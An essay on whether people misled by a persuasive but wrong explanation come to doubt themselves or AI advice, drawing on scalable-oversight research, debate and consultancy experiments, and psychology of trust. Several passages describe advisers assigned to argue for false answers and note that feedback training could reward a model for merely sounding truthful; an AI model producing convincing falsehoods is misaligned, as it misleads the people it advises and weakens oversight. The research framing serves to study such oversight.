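# Does being misled by a convincing explanation make people doubt their own judgement, and what does it do to trust in AI advice?

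## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

AI systems that answer questions usually give reasons along with the answer, and the reasons can look good even when the answer is wrong. A misleading explanation is a set of reasons that makes a wrong answer look right, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and AI safety have studied a good deal how easily such explanations persuade people. They have paid less attention to whether a person who finds out she was misled comes to doubt herself, the system that advised her, AI advice in general, or nothing at all.

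Suppose a reader is asked why the station's engineer in a long science-fiction story refuses to board the last ship home. The two possible answers are that he is afraid of the flight or that he is hiding a stowaway. She has only had time to skim the story, and would put the probability of fear at 70 per cent. She asks an AI system, which argues convincingly for the stowaway, using two quotations about a second bunk and some missing rations. She changes her mind, puts the stowaway at 80 per cent and submits that answer. The quotations are genuine, but the bunk and the rations were for the engineer's cat, and the screen then shows her that the correct answer is fear.

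She could now doubt any of the following:

1. Her first judgement, meaning the answer she leaned to before any advice arrived. This would be an odd lesson to draw here, since her first judgement was right. But she gave it up quickly, and she may remember the episode simply as a question she got wrong.
2. Her ability to weigh arguments. She read a bad argument with some care and took it for a good one.
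3. This adviser. Perhaps the system is poor at fiction, or somebody set it up to argue for the wrong side.
4. AI advice as a whole, which can shade into general scepticism, a lower readiness to believe any message of the kind, true or false.

Or she may shrug, decide that the question was hard, and carry on as before.

The consequences depend on which of these she doubts. If she doubts only this system, she can ask another one. If she doubts her ability to weigh arguments, asking another system won't help, and she has a reason to stop reading arguments altogether, including honest ones. If she doubts her first judgements, she may be easier to talk out of the next one.

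The story also has three stages that are easy to confuse. First, the argument persuades the reader, lowering her confidence that the answer is fear from 70 per cent to 20. Then she finds out she was misled, which takes only a second because the answer appears on the screen. Last comes the after-effect, which is any change in how she treats her own judgement and the next piece of advice. Most studies measure only persuasion, which is reasonable but provides little evidence about the after-effect, and either can occur without the other. If the reader had stuck with fear, she would still have seen the system argue for a wrong answer, and could have lost trust in it without being persuaded. Someone who is misled and never finds out has no reason to doubt either their own judgement or the system.

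The conjecture that being misled by a convincing explanation makes people doubt themselves comes from an appendix to a New York University study by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. People in the study judged between written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The researchers suggested that a convincing but misleading explanation "could cause workers to second guess their intuitions" and rely only on what the passage says, but they did not test this.

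### Why researchers show people false arguments

Experimenters give people arguments they know to be false because of a problem that AI researchers call scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. A person who knows less than the system cannot simply mark its answers, so she has to get reliable answers from an adviser she has no straightforward way to check. Nobody can tell in advance how well people can do this.

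One way to find out now is an experiment called sandwiching, based on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The experimenters pick a task that the AI system is better at than the participants but worse at than some group of experts. The participants work with the system and try to reach answers they can justifiably be sure of. The experts give no help and only mark the answers at the end. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) explains that reading time stands in for expertise in the New York University project. Anyone who spends twenty minutes with the story counts as an expert on it, and the person who must decide, like the reader with the engineer and the cat, has far less time than that.

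If the adviser in such an experiment were always right, people could score perfectly by agreeing with everything, and their scores would measure only how readily they agree. So the experimenters need cases in which the adviser is wrong in a way that takes some effort to spot. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sets out what a useful test requires. The experimenters must know the true answer and the judge must not, the false answer must be plausible, the advisers must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. Without that last condition, the judge has no basis for a decision, like someone listening to two people argue about a coin that only they have seen.

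The same essay points out that an AI system trained on human ratings might learn no standard of truth apart from what people rate as best. It could then produce plausible wrong answers without doing anything we would want to call lying, so a person misled by it need not conclude that it meant to deceive them. In 2019 AI systems could not argue well enough in ordinary language for such tests, so the essay proposed that people play the advisers. The New York University researchers did this in 2022, and human writers standing in for an AI wrote the misleading arguments in their study.

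Two set-ups recur in this research. In both, the judge is the person who must decide which answer is right after reading the arguments.

In a debate, two advisers argue for competing answers before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines this as a game in which both debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to win. The hope rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the engineer's case, a second system would argue for fear. It would have a strong incentive to find the cat and quote the line in which the cat gets its rations, and the first system would then have to account for the cat or lose. If the claim holds, training systems to win debates should push them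 towards honesty, since dishonest arguments would tend to fail. The paper states that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and a large part of answering it would be testing human judges.

A debate also ensures that someone argues for a wrong answer whenever the debaters disagree and only one answer is right. Bowman and colleagues see this as useful for research. When a model that is helpful in ordinary use argues the wrong side, it is under pressure to find the most compelling evidence for a falsehood, which gives the human participants a hard and fairly realistic challenge.

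In a consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser, the consultant, who may be arguing for a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. The judge sees two possible answers, and the consultant must defend one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. The judge can question the consultant for as many rounds as she likes. This matches debate in that each side there is also equally likely to be right, and it means that a judge who always agrees with the consultant does no better than chance.

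Another reason the researchers made the consultant argue for falsehoods was to create a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common training method, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards a model for sounding truthful. It might therefore accidentally produce the behaviour that the researchers required of the consultant.

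The opening case is a consultancy in this broad sense, and so is much everyday AI use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultant. But everyday systems are not randomly assigned to argue for falsehoods, and some newer work drops that assignment too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a form of consultancy that has no "forced false advocacy". The difference matters more for the after-effect than for persuasion, because someone who finds out that the experimenters ordered her adviser to mislead her has learned something about the experiment, while an unprompted error is evidence about the adviser.

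The procedure of Michael and colleagues contains all three stages. The judge first estimates how likely each answer is, then reads and asks questions, then gives final probabilities, and then sees the correct answer. The researchers showed the correct answer immediately because they wanted judges to adjust their strategy after mistakes, so they were relying on an after-effect to improve the judges. The score depends on the final probabilities, so it is settled just before the judge learns the correct answer. The researchers also note that people who use a debate system in practice may not get such feedback.

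### Trust, reliance and calibration

The source text is the document a question is about, such as the story in the opening case. Readers can check an explanation against it. A text snippet is a short passage quoted from the source text to support an answer, like the lines about the bunk and the rations. Snippets are harder to fake than arguments, but someone still chooses which ones to show, and the reader in the opening case reached the wrong answer even though she saw two accurate quotations.

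Self-trust is a person's confidence in their own judgement. Foley (2009), in *The Importance of Intellectual Self-Trust*, separates trust in one's opinions from trust in the faculties and methods that produce them, and adds that trust in one tends to carry over to the other. For the reader, the opinion is "he is afraid of the flight" and the faculty is her ability to weigh an argument. The opinion was right, but the faculty failed. If Foley is right, losing trust in one may also lower her trust in the other. Losing some self-trust is not always bad. Tanesini (2019), in *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust*, describes arrogant forms of self-trust as well as timid and servile ones, so a reader who started out too sure of herself might be better off after being misled.

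Adviser trust is how reliable or well-meaning a person takes the source of advice to be. Most research on AI advice builds on Lee and See, who in *Trust in automation* define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Philosophers tend to use the word differently, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them treat trust as a special kind of reliance that leaves a person open to betrayal. Reliance, in Lee and See's sense, is behaviour, meaning whether a person follows the advice, partly follows it or ignores it.

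Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong, as the reader did when she submitted the stowaway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, pairs it with under-reliance, which is rejecting advice that is right. A reader who vows never to listen to an AI system again will avoid overreliance, but she will also reject good advice. Ideally, she would have discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

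Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated reader is right on about 80 per cent of the questions on which she claims to be 80 per cent sure. Her 80 per cent for the stowaway does not by itself make her badly calibrated, since one answer in five at that level should be wrong. It takes many answers to tell. Michael and colleagues built an incentive for calibration into their scoring. A judge receives

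$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she chose to prolong the session. Leaving the length penalty aside, the reader would have scored about −0.5 had she stayed at 70 per cent for fear. At 20 per cent she scores about −2.3, which is worse than the −1 she would get for admitting that she had no idea. Over many questions a judge does best under this rule by reporting what she really believes. Lee and See use the same word for something else, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. A reader can be well calibrated about her own answers and still trust the system far too much.

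Trust and reliance need separate measurements because each can change without the other. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", which also depends on time, workload and self-confidence. If the reader has only a minute left, she might follow a system she thinks poorly of because she has no time to search the story herself, whereas with an hour she might check every line from a system she thinks highly of. In the first case, a questionnaire about trust would mispredict what she does, and a count of accepted answers would not show what she thinks of the system. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, draws the same distinction and recommends that researchers record, where possible, whether people accept, reject or verify advice, as well as asking what they intend to do.

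Researchers usually measure trust with survey items, which can be about another person, an AI or oneself. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) has people rate "The advisor is trustworthy" for a human adviser and a matching statement for the AI assistant. For self-trust, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) asks people before and after a task how confident they are in themselves and, separately, in the AI. For reliance on numerical advice, *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who prices a house at 200,000, gets an estimate of 300,000 from the system and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of one half.

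All measures of reliance are complicated by the fact that a person can agree with a system's advice without being influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis point out that the two may reach the same answer independently. Unless researchers record a reader's first judgement before showing the advice, they cannot distinguish a reader who already thought "stowaway" from one whom the advice persuaded.

Behaviour after a reader discovers she was misled is even harder to interpret. If she skips the system's argument on the next question and goes straight to the story, she may have decided that the system is unreliable, or she may think it is generally reliable but that she can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones. To distinguish these doubts, a study would have to ask separately about her confidence in herself and her trust in the system, both before and after the discovery, and then give her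 further questions on which the system is sometimes right.

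## What theory says people should and will doubt after being misled

The stowaway mistake should lower the reader's opinion of the adviser more if poor advisers make such mistakes much more often than good ones do, and less if the difference is small. The same reasoning applies to her opinion of herself, but she made two judgements about the engineer. She was right in her hunch and wrong about the argument.

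### What a misled person ought to conclude

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Before the question, the reader thinks her hunches (her first judgements about stories like this one) are equally likely to be good or poor, and she thinks the same of the adviser. Good hunches are right 80 per cent of the time and a good adviser 90 per cent. Poor hunches and poor advisers are right 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. The errors are independent, so a wrong hunch doesn't make the adviser any more likely to be wrong.

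By Bayes' rule, her belief that the adviser is good, after one wrong answer, should be

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.05}{0.30} \approx 0.17$$

The same calculation for a hunch that turned out right gives 0.40/0.65, or about 62 per cent.

| What happened | Belief that her hunches are good | Chance her next hunch is right | Belief that the adviser is good | Chance the adviser's next answer is right |
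|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 65% | 50% | 70% |
| Hunch right, adviser wrong | 62% | 68% | 17% | 57% |
| Both wrong | 29% | 59% | 17% | 57% |

When a question has only two answers, anyone whom an adviser talks into the wrong one must have started with the right one, so she has reason to trust her hunches more than she did before. Parrish and colleagues conjectured that misled people second-guess their intuitions. That doubt would be unjustified for anyone who was misled into changing her answer in a two-answer task like theirs. It could be justified for someone whose wrong hunch the adviser confirmed, or for someone who moved from one wrong answer to another on a question with three or more answers.

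She should now trust her weighing of arguments less. Suppose a good weigher picks the right side 80 per cent of the time after reading, a poor one does so 50 per cent of the time, and she thought herself equally likely to be either. Having picked the wrong side, she should put the chance that she is a good weigher at 0.10/0.35, or 29 per cent. Before this one wrong answer, she could expect both her hunches and her weighing to be right 65 per cent of the time. Now she can expect 68 per cent from a hunch and 59 per cent from reading the argument and deciding, so on these numbers she would do better to skip the argument.

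She concludes so much from one mistake only because she began with no idea how good she was at weighing arguments. If she had started out 95 per cent sure that she was good at it, the same mistake would leave her 88 per cent sure.

The more skilful a misleading explanation is, the less reason it gives its victim to doubt herself. If it was good enough to fool a good weigher 40 per cent of the time, her belief that she is one falls only to 44 per cent. If it fools good and poor weighers equally often, falling for it is no evidence about her ability, and she may reasonably conclude that the question was hard. Similarly, if the adviser was under orders to mislead her, her belief in its ability should stay at 50 per cent, because a good adviser would have misled her as surely as a poor one.

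The weakest assumption here is that the reader and the adviser make errors independently. A confusing passage can mislead both, so a shared error is partly evidence that the passage was confusing, and confidence in each should drop by less than the table's last row shows. Whether the reader should also doubt other AI systems depends on how far they tend to fail on the same questions as this one, which she can't learn from a single question.

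### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers have argued at length about how a person should respond to evidence that she has reasoned badly. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) uses the title's term to distinguish this from evidence about the subject she was reasoning about. Learning about the cat is ordinary evidence, because the cat explains the missing rations without a stowaway. Learning that she fell for a bad argument should affect how sure she is the next time an argument convinces her, but not her view of who was aboard the station.

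In Christensen's clearest case, a volunteer solves a simple logic puzzle by reasoning that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. He then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people hopeless at such puzzles but leaves them feeling normal. Christensen holds that he should become much less confident, even if he is one of the 20 per cent who are immune. The premises still entail his answer, and he can see that they do, but he has to set that reasoning aside, or "bracket" it. Otherwise he could argue that his answer is plainly right and so he must be immune, as the drugged subjects also insist in videos he has watched. A misled reader who thinks "but this argument really is sound" about the next argument is in a similar position, because the stowaway argument felt sound too.

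The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* quotes a rule that suggests how far the reader's confidence should drop. Adam Elga proposed it for disagreements between people. Roughly, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself of being right before thinking the matter through, knowing only the circumstances. If the reader applies the rule to her own weighing of an argument, using the invented numbers, that chance is 59 per cent, however sound the next argument looks.

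Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, whose objections the encyclopedia sets out, disagrees. She points out that evidence which entails a conclusion still entails it after the bad news arrives. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, it can't also require the volunteer to give up his answer. Adding exceptions to the rule, or ranking some rules above others, raises the same question about the exceptions and the ranking. Some philosophers conclude that he should keep his answer while also believing that he probably reasoned badly. Sophie Horowitz replies that a person who did this over many puzzles could count all the answers she kept as correct and conclude from the total that nothing was ever wrong with her reasoning. Others say he should dismiss the bad news altogether, which looks dogmatic.

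These objections apply when the original reasoning was good, and the reader's reasoning about the stowaway was not. But they matter for her next question. If the next argument is sound and she follows it correctly, Lasonen-Aarnio's side would have her accept it, while Christensen would have her hold back because she can't yet tell her good reasoning from her bad. Holding back means turning down some good advice, but that loss seems acceptable for someone who really does weigh arguments poorly. In the encyclopedia's main example, a pilot learns that thin air may have muddled her fuel calculation and flies on to Hawaii anyway, and I expect few people outside philosophy would defend her.

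Self-doubt of this kind also needs a limit, or it spreads to everything. The encyclopedia describes two versions of the bracketing rule. The first requires people to give up a belief whenever they lack an independent reason to trust the thinking behind it, which would leave them with hardly any beliefs. The second requires them to revise only as far as they have a good independent reason to think they went wrong, and Katia Vavova and Christensen think this avoids the problem. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes someone who learns that she is bad at statistical thinking. She has reason to doubt her statistical conclusions but not her spelling. By the same standard, the reader should doubt her handling of arguments that rest on a few selected quotations, but can still trust herself to add up a bill. When she judges the next such argument, she should doubt her verdict even if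 she rejects it, because she is relying on the same suspect faculty.

The blogger Scott Alexander adopted a more drastic policy of refusing to let any argument about ancient history change his mind. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He went on to read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now sides with the professors. He reasons that if a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, its convincingness is no evidence, and he should stick with what he believed before.

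The reasoning is valid, but it requires that arguments convince equally often whether their conclusions are true or false, which is a strict condition. Suppose that arguments for true conclusions convince a reader 80 per cent of the time and arguments for false ones 40 per cent. Being convinced should then double her odds that a claim is true, raising its probability from 50 per cent to 67, and she would lose information by ignoring it. Alexander restricts his policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, where the condition is more plausible, and says he trusts his own reason in most other cases. He also admits the drawback that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. His suggestion that most people do, and should, protect themselves this way rests on his own experience and some anecdotes.

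His policy is also easy to confuse with trusting one's hunches, but his own hunch was that Velikovsky was right, and he relied on the experts instead. A reader alone with a science-fiction story has no experts to consult.

### What people are likely to do instead

Few people will work through Bayes' rule after getting a question wrong. Psychologists and engineers have proposed several accounts of how trust changes after such a mistake, and these accounts differ on whom people blame.

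One account comes from research on people who supervise automatic machinery. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and a 1994 paper by Lee and Moray with the same title treat the decision to use automation as a comparison. Operators tend to leave the work to the machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the job by hand, and to take over when their self-confidence is higher. The gap between trust and self-confidence therefore matters more than the level of either. If being misled lowers a person's trust in the adviser and self-confidence by the same amount, they should rely on the adviser as much as before. If it lowers self-confidence more, they should rely on the adviser more than before.

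In the invented example, the adviser starts ahead of the reader's hunch, by 70 per cent to 65. After the adviser talks her out of a right answer, her hunch is ahead by 68 to 57. If she forgets that her hunch was right and remembers only that she got the question wrong, her hunch is ahead by only 59 to 57.

This account is hard to apply to explanations because an automatic pump controller doesn't offer arguments. Its operator compares his trust in it with one kind of self-confidence, his confidence that he can run the pump. The reader of an explanation has two kinds, confidence in her hunches and confidence in her ability to weigh arguments, and after the stowaway these should move in opposite directions. Lee and Moray's comparison doesn't specify which of them she will set against her trust in the adviser. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation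 Use*, also studies task difficulty, which adds a further complication because a wrong answer can result from either a hard question or a reader's weak judgement.

Research on advice between people suggests that a misled reader will trust the adviser less but trust her own judgement about as much as before. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion (egocentric discounting). They also formed a view of an adviser quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

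People may be quite reasonable to revise their trust more after a wrong answer than after a right one. In the invented example, one wrong answer divides the odds that the adviser is good by five, while one right answer multiplies them by only 1.8, so the adviser would need three right answers in a row to make up for one error. The effects differ because good advisers seldom err, while poor ones are often right by luck. Discounting advice is harder to defend. *Seeking advice*, a paper on how people sample other opinions, calls it the most consistent finding in this area and notes that people would usually do better to average their own estimate with the advice. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* cautions that the right weight depends on how accurate the adviser is, and that participants and researchers may see this differently.

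One explanation for discounting advice is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, an adviser that gives its reasons removes some of what protects the reader's trust in their own judgement. *Decision-making for a social world*, a Cognition and Culture comment on the research, offers an evolutionary explanation instead. What other people tell us can be misleading, so it makes sense to favour our own beliefs somewhat, and argument developed as a way to get good information past this defence.

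Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, claim that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Some check whether a speaker is competent and means well. Others check whether a message fits with what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we loosely monitor where they are going and pay more attention when someone seems drunk.

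Sperber and colleagues contrast this with an older view, which they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people first believe what they hear and examine it later, if at all. Gilbert and his colleagues showed people invented facts about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants could infer nothing from learning that a statement about a Monishna was false, so they had no reason to keep track of it. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood mattered, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. The two views lead to different expectations about what happens after someone is misled. On Gilbert's view, discovering the error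 could make her start checking what she is told. On Sperber and colleagues' view, she was already checking and still missed the error, so being more alert next time will help only if she knows what to look for.

Sperber and colleagues also describe what happens when a trusted source contradicts a belief. The listener has to lower her confidence in either the source or the belief, and they expect her to make the smallest revision that restores consistency. They are writing about the moment a message arrives, but the idea extends naturally to the moment the right answer appears on the screen. The reader has believed for years that she is a competent judge of arguments, and she has known the adviser for ten minutes, so losing faith in the adviser is a much smaller revision than doubting her own judgement. Vervets and rhesus monkeys also seem to lower their trust in unreliable sources, since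 they stop reacting to alarm calls from an individual that has repeatedly raised false alarms. For a long-time user of one AI system who has never thought of herself as good at arguing, the smallest revision would instead be to doubt herself.

The vigilance account also gives a reason to expect doubt to spread to other topics. Sperber and colleagues observe that trust ought to vary with the topic and the circumstances, but that keeping track of these takes effort, so people often settle for a general impression. A reader who has seen the system fail only at fiction might therefore decide that it is bad at everything.

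Kathleen Vohs, Roy Baumeister and Jason Chin give the person who was misled a much larger share of the blame. In *Feeling Duped* (2007), they describe an unpleasant emotion that people have when they think someone took advantage of them and that their own decisions were partly to blame. As Vohs told Popular Science for *The sucker's dilemma*, people who feel duped "see an element of themselves in what occurred". They coined the word "sugrophobia" for the fear of being a sucker. They think some people have much more of it than others, and that those with little of it may not notice when someone dupes them. Going over the episode afterwards can make the fear worse, but it can also yield useful lessons.

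The fear of being cheated also causes problems. Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who studies the moral psychology of contracts, writes in Time's *Why We Hate Being Scammed* that people go far out of their way to avoid feeling cheated. In *Don't let them fool you*, she argues that too much scepticism makes it harder for people to trust one another and cooperate.

*Sucker Rumination*, an experiment that builds on this account, compared participants who were told they had recently been duped with a control group. Among those who felt duped, people who tend to blame themselves harshly were less likely than others to avoid the source of the deception. That tendency could not be assigned at random, so these people may have differed in other ways, and the setting was shopping. Still, the result counts against the idea that someone who feels bad enough about a mistake will learn from it. One possible explanation,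 based on Lee and Moray's comparison, is that someone who has lost faith in her own judgement has less self-confidence to weigh against her trust in the source that misled her, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

Yaniv and Kleinberger's findings and the vigilance account therefore point to doubt about the adviser, while Vohs, Baumeister and Chin point to doubt about oneself. They may conflict partly because *Feeling Duped* deals mainly with economic exchange, in which somebody gains from the deception. A reader who regards the stowaway argument as a machine's honest error has no one to feel duped by, and may only trust the machine less. If she thinks a company or an experimenter set out to fool her, she is more likely to blame herself. The accounts also conflict over the next argument. Alexander's policy is to refuse it, whereas the self-blaming participants in *Sucker Rumination*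 were more inclined to try again.

### Telling true from false, and believing less

A person who grows more careful after being misled may have become better at telling true claims from false ones, or only more sceptical of claims in general. Either change can make her reject more false claims, so the two can look identical unless her responses to true claims are also examined.

Suppose a reader used to accept 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. After being misled, she accepts 60 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. She now accepts half as many false claims but also rejects more true ones, so if half the claims she meets are true, her overall accuracy is unchanged. She was right 70 per cent of the time before (the average of 80 per cent of true claims accepted and 60 per cent of false claims rejected), and she is still right 70 per cent of the time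 (the average of 60 and 80).

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two changes, treats each claim as producing some feeling of convincingness. True claims feel more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, and the person accepts whatever passes a threshold. The measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

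$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

Hits are the share of true claims she accepts, and false alarms are the share of false claims she accepts. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes about 0.84. The formula assumes that the feelings follow normal curves of equal width. Before the bad experience,

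$$d' = z(0.80) - z(0.40) = 0.84 - (-0.25) \approx 1.1$$

and afterwards,

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.20) = 0.25 - (-0.84) \approx 1.1$$

Her ability to tell true from false has not changed, but her threshold for believing has. The criterion measures this threshold. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two *z* values, and it rises from about −0.3, a lean towards believing, to +0.3, an equal lean towards disbelief.

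If she had learned something useful from the engineer's cat, such as asking what else a quotation might refer to, she might still accept 80 per cent of true claims but only 20 per cent of false ones. She would then be right 80 per cent of the time, with a d′ of about 1.7.

Whether plain scepticism helps depends on how many of the claims are true. The reader's new, higher threshold lowers her score from 76 per cent to 64 if four in five claims are true, but raises it from 64 per cent to 76 if only one in five is. Raising the threshold is therefore sensible after learning that an adviser is usually wrong, but harmful after one memorable error by an adviser that is usually right.

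The same arithmetic shows how much accuracy people would lose through Alexander's helplessness. Someone with a d′ of zero can't tell true claims from false ones, so when half of them are true she will be right 50 per cent of the time wherever she sets her threshold. She loses no accuracy by refusing to listen, and she saves the time she would have spent reading. The reader with a d′ of 1.1 would drop from 70 per cent to 50 if she rejected everything.

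The questions asked after the discovery therefore need to include some on which the adviser is right. Researchers who show this reader only false claims will see her acceptance fall from 40 per cent to 20, and may well conclude wrongly that she learned to spot misleading explanations.

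## Experiments in which judges read arguments written to mislead

In the New York University experiment of April 2022, half of the arguments supported the right answer, and the judges learned after every question whether they had chosen correctly. A study of how being misled affects people afterwards would need both features, but Parrish and colleagues were testing whether people with too little time to read a story answer questions about it more accurately when they see an argument for each side.

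People wrote the arguments because language models in early 2022 handled long texts poorly, and Bowman expected skilled writers to show more clearly whether the approach was worth pursuing.

The texts came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each question, the researchers kept the right option and the most tempting of the three wrong ones. A wrong option qualified if people answering under a time limit had picked it at least three times out of five, or if more than half of those who had read the whole passage thought it was the best decoy.

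Fourteen freelance writers read the passages. For each question, a writer argued for one assigned answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three text snippets to support it. Writers earned $18 per passage, plus a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had argued for. The bonus was 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The researchers did not reveal which answers were right until the judges had finished, though a writer who had just read the passage would often have known.

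The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the passage. Depending on the condition, they saw the passage alone, with snippets for both answers, or with both snippets and arguments. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. Each judge did all three conditions in a random, balanced order and never judged the same question in more than one.

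About one question in ten was an attention check. When the judge had snippets or arguments, the researchers paired the wrong answer with ones from a different question, so that anyone who was reading would notice. The median worker got 88.9 per cent of these checks right, so most workers were trying.

### The spaceman and the gold watch

Parrish and colleagues print one question in full, about a magazine story, *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963). Si Pond, the only trained space pilot left, retires at thirty. His employers give him a banquet and a gold watch, although they would rather have him back at work. He goes to Manhattan to celebrate, and in a hotel bar called the Kudos Room, a woman named Natalie recognises him from the broadcast of the banquet.

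The question is what clearly showed Si's humbleness. The right answer is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room, and the wrong answer is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet.

The writer who defended the banquet argued that Si lived among people who prized status and high living, but that he cared for neither and wanted only enough money for necessities. All three snippets are genuine. In one, Si's employers think he has too few shares to retire on, but he doesn't share their standards. In another, he decides that a limited income is better than two or three more trips. In the third, he wishes for "something a bit more tangible" than a watch. A judge with only a minute to read would see a man of modest wants, which is close enough to a humble man.

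The last snippet stops mid-sentence, just before Reynolds says Si would have preferred "a few shares of Variable Basic to add to his portfolio". Those words would have fitted within the 250-character snippet limit. During the speeches, Si is grinning inwardly because his employers can no longer make him fly. Before going out, he pins on his space badge because he thinks a bit of prestige never hurts. The only quaint thing in the banquet scene is the watch, which winds itself as its owner moves.

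The writer arguing for the correct answer missed the best evidence. The writer claims that Si plays down his accomplishments, but cites a snippet in which he only confirms that he is wearing a space pin. A little later, Natalie admires his six runs to the planets, and Si replies "modestly" that two of them went only to the Moon. A judge who ignored both arguments and searched the passage for "modest" would have found that line.

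A judge misled by the argument about the banquet would have had trouble learning from the correction, which told her only that she was wrong. She might reasonably have decided that the question was a matter of taste, since a man who wears his badge for prestige isn't obviously being humble in the bar either. Beth Barnes, commenting on Bowman's post, described a similar difficulty in her own experiments with debates about stories. Her debaters often could not say why they thought a text implied something, so they could not argue the point properly.

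### How accurate the judges were

The judges were most accurate with snippets and no arguments, and least accurate with the passage alone. Parrish and colleagues show this for the 194 main judges in a chart of how many of the three people who judged each question got it right, but print no percentages for it. They do print percentages for questions grouped by how the wrong option had qualified, but do not specify whether these cover the 194 main judges or a smaller pilot group whose choices determined the writers' bonuses.

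| How the wrong option qualified | Passage alone | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tempted hurried readers and was the best decoy for full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It tempted hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| It was the best decoy for full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The conditions rank in the same order for accuracy in every row and in the chart. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with the passage and snippets than with the passage alone. When they were also given arguments, their accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues report no significance test for these gaps, and they conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. According to Bowman, people who answer without a time limit are right about 90 per cent of the time.

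We can't work out from these figures how many judges the misleading arguments persuaded, because people who read the passage without any arguments also chose the wrong answer about a third of the time. Judges could not choose an answer until the timer had started and the arguments were on the screen, so the experiment did not record what any judge thought before seeing them.

Judges may not have read the arguments closely either. The median judge took 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without them. Two full-length arguments total roughly 170 words, too many to read carefully in the extra three seconds, so judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the passage. Some pilot judges had complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, but extending the limit to 90 and then 120 seconds barely changed accuracy.

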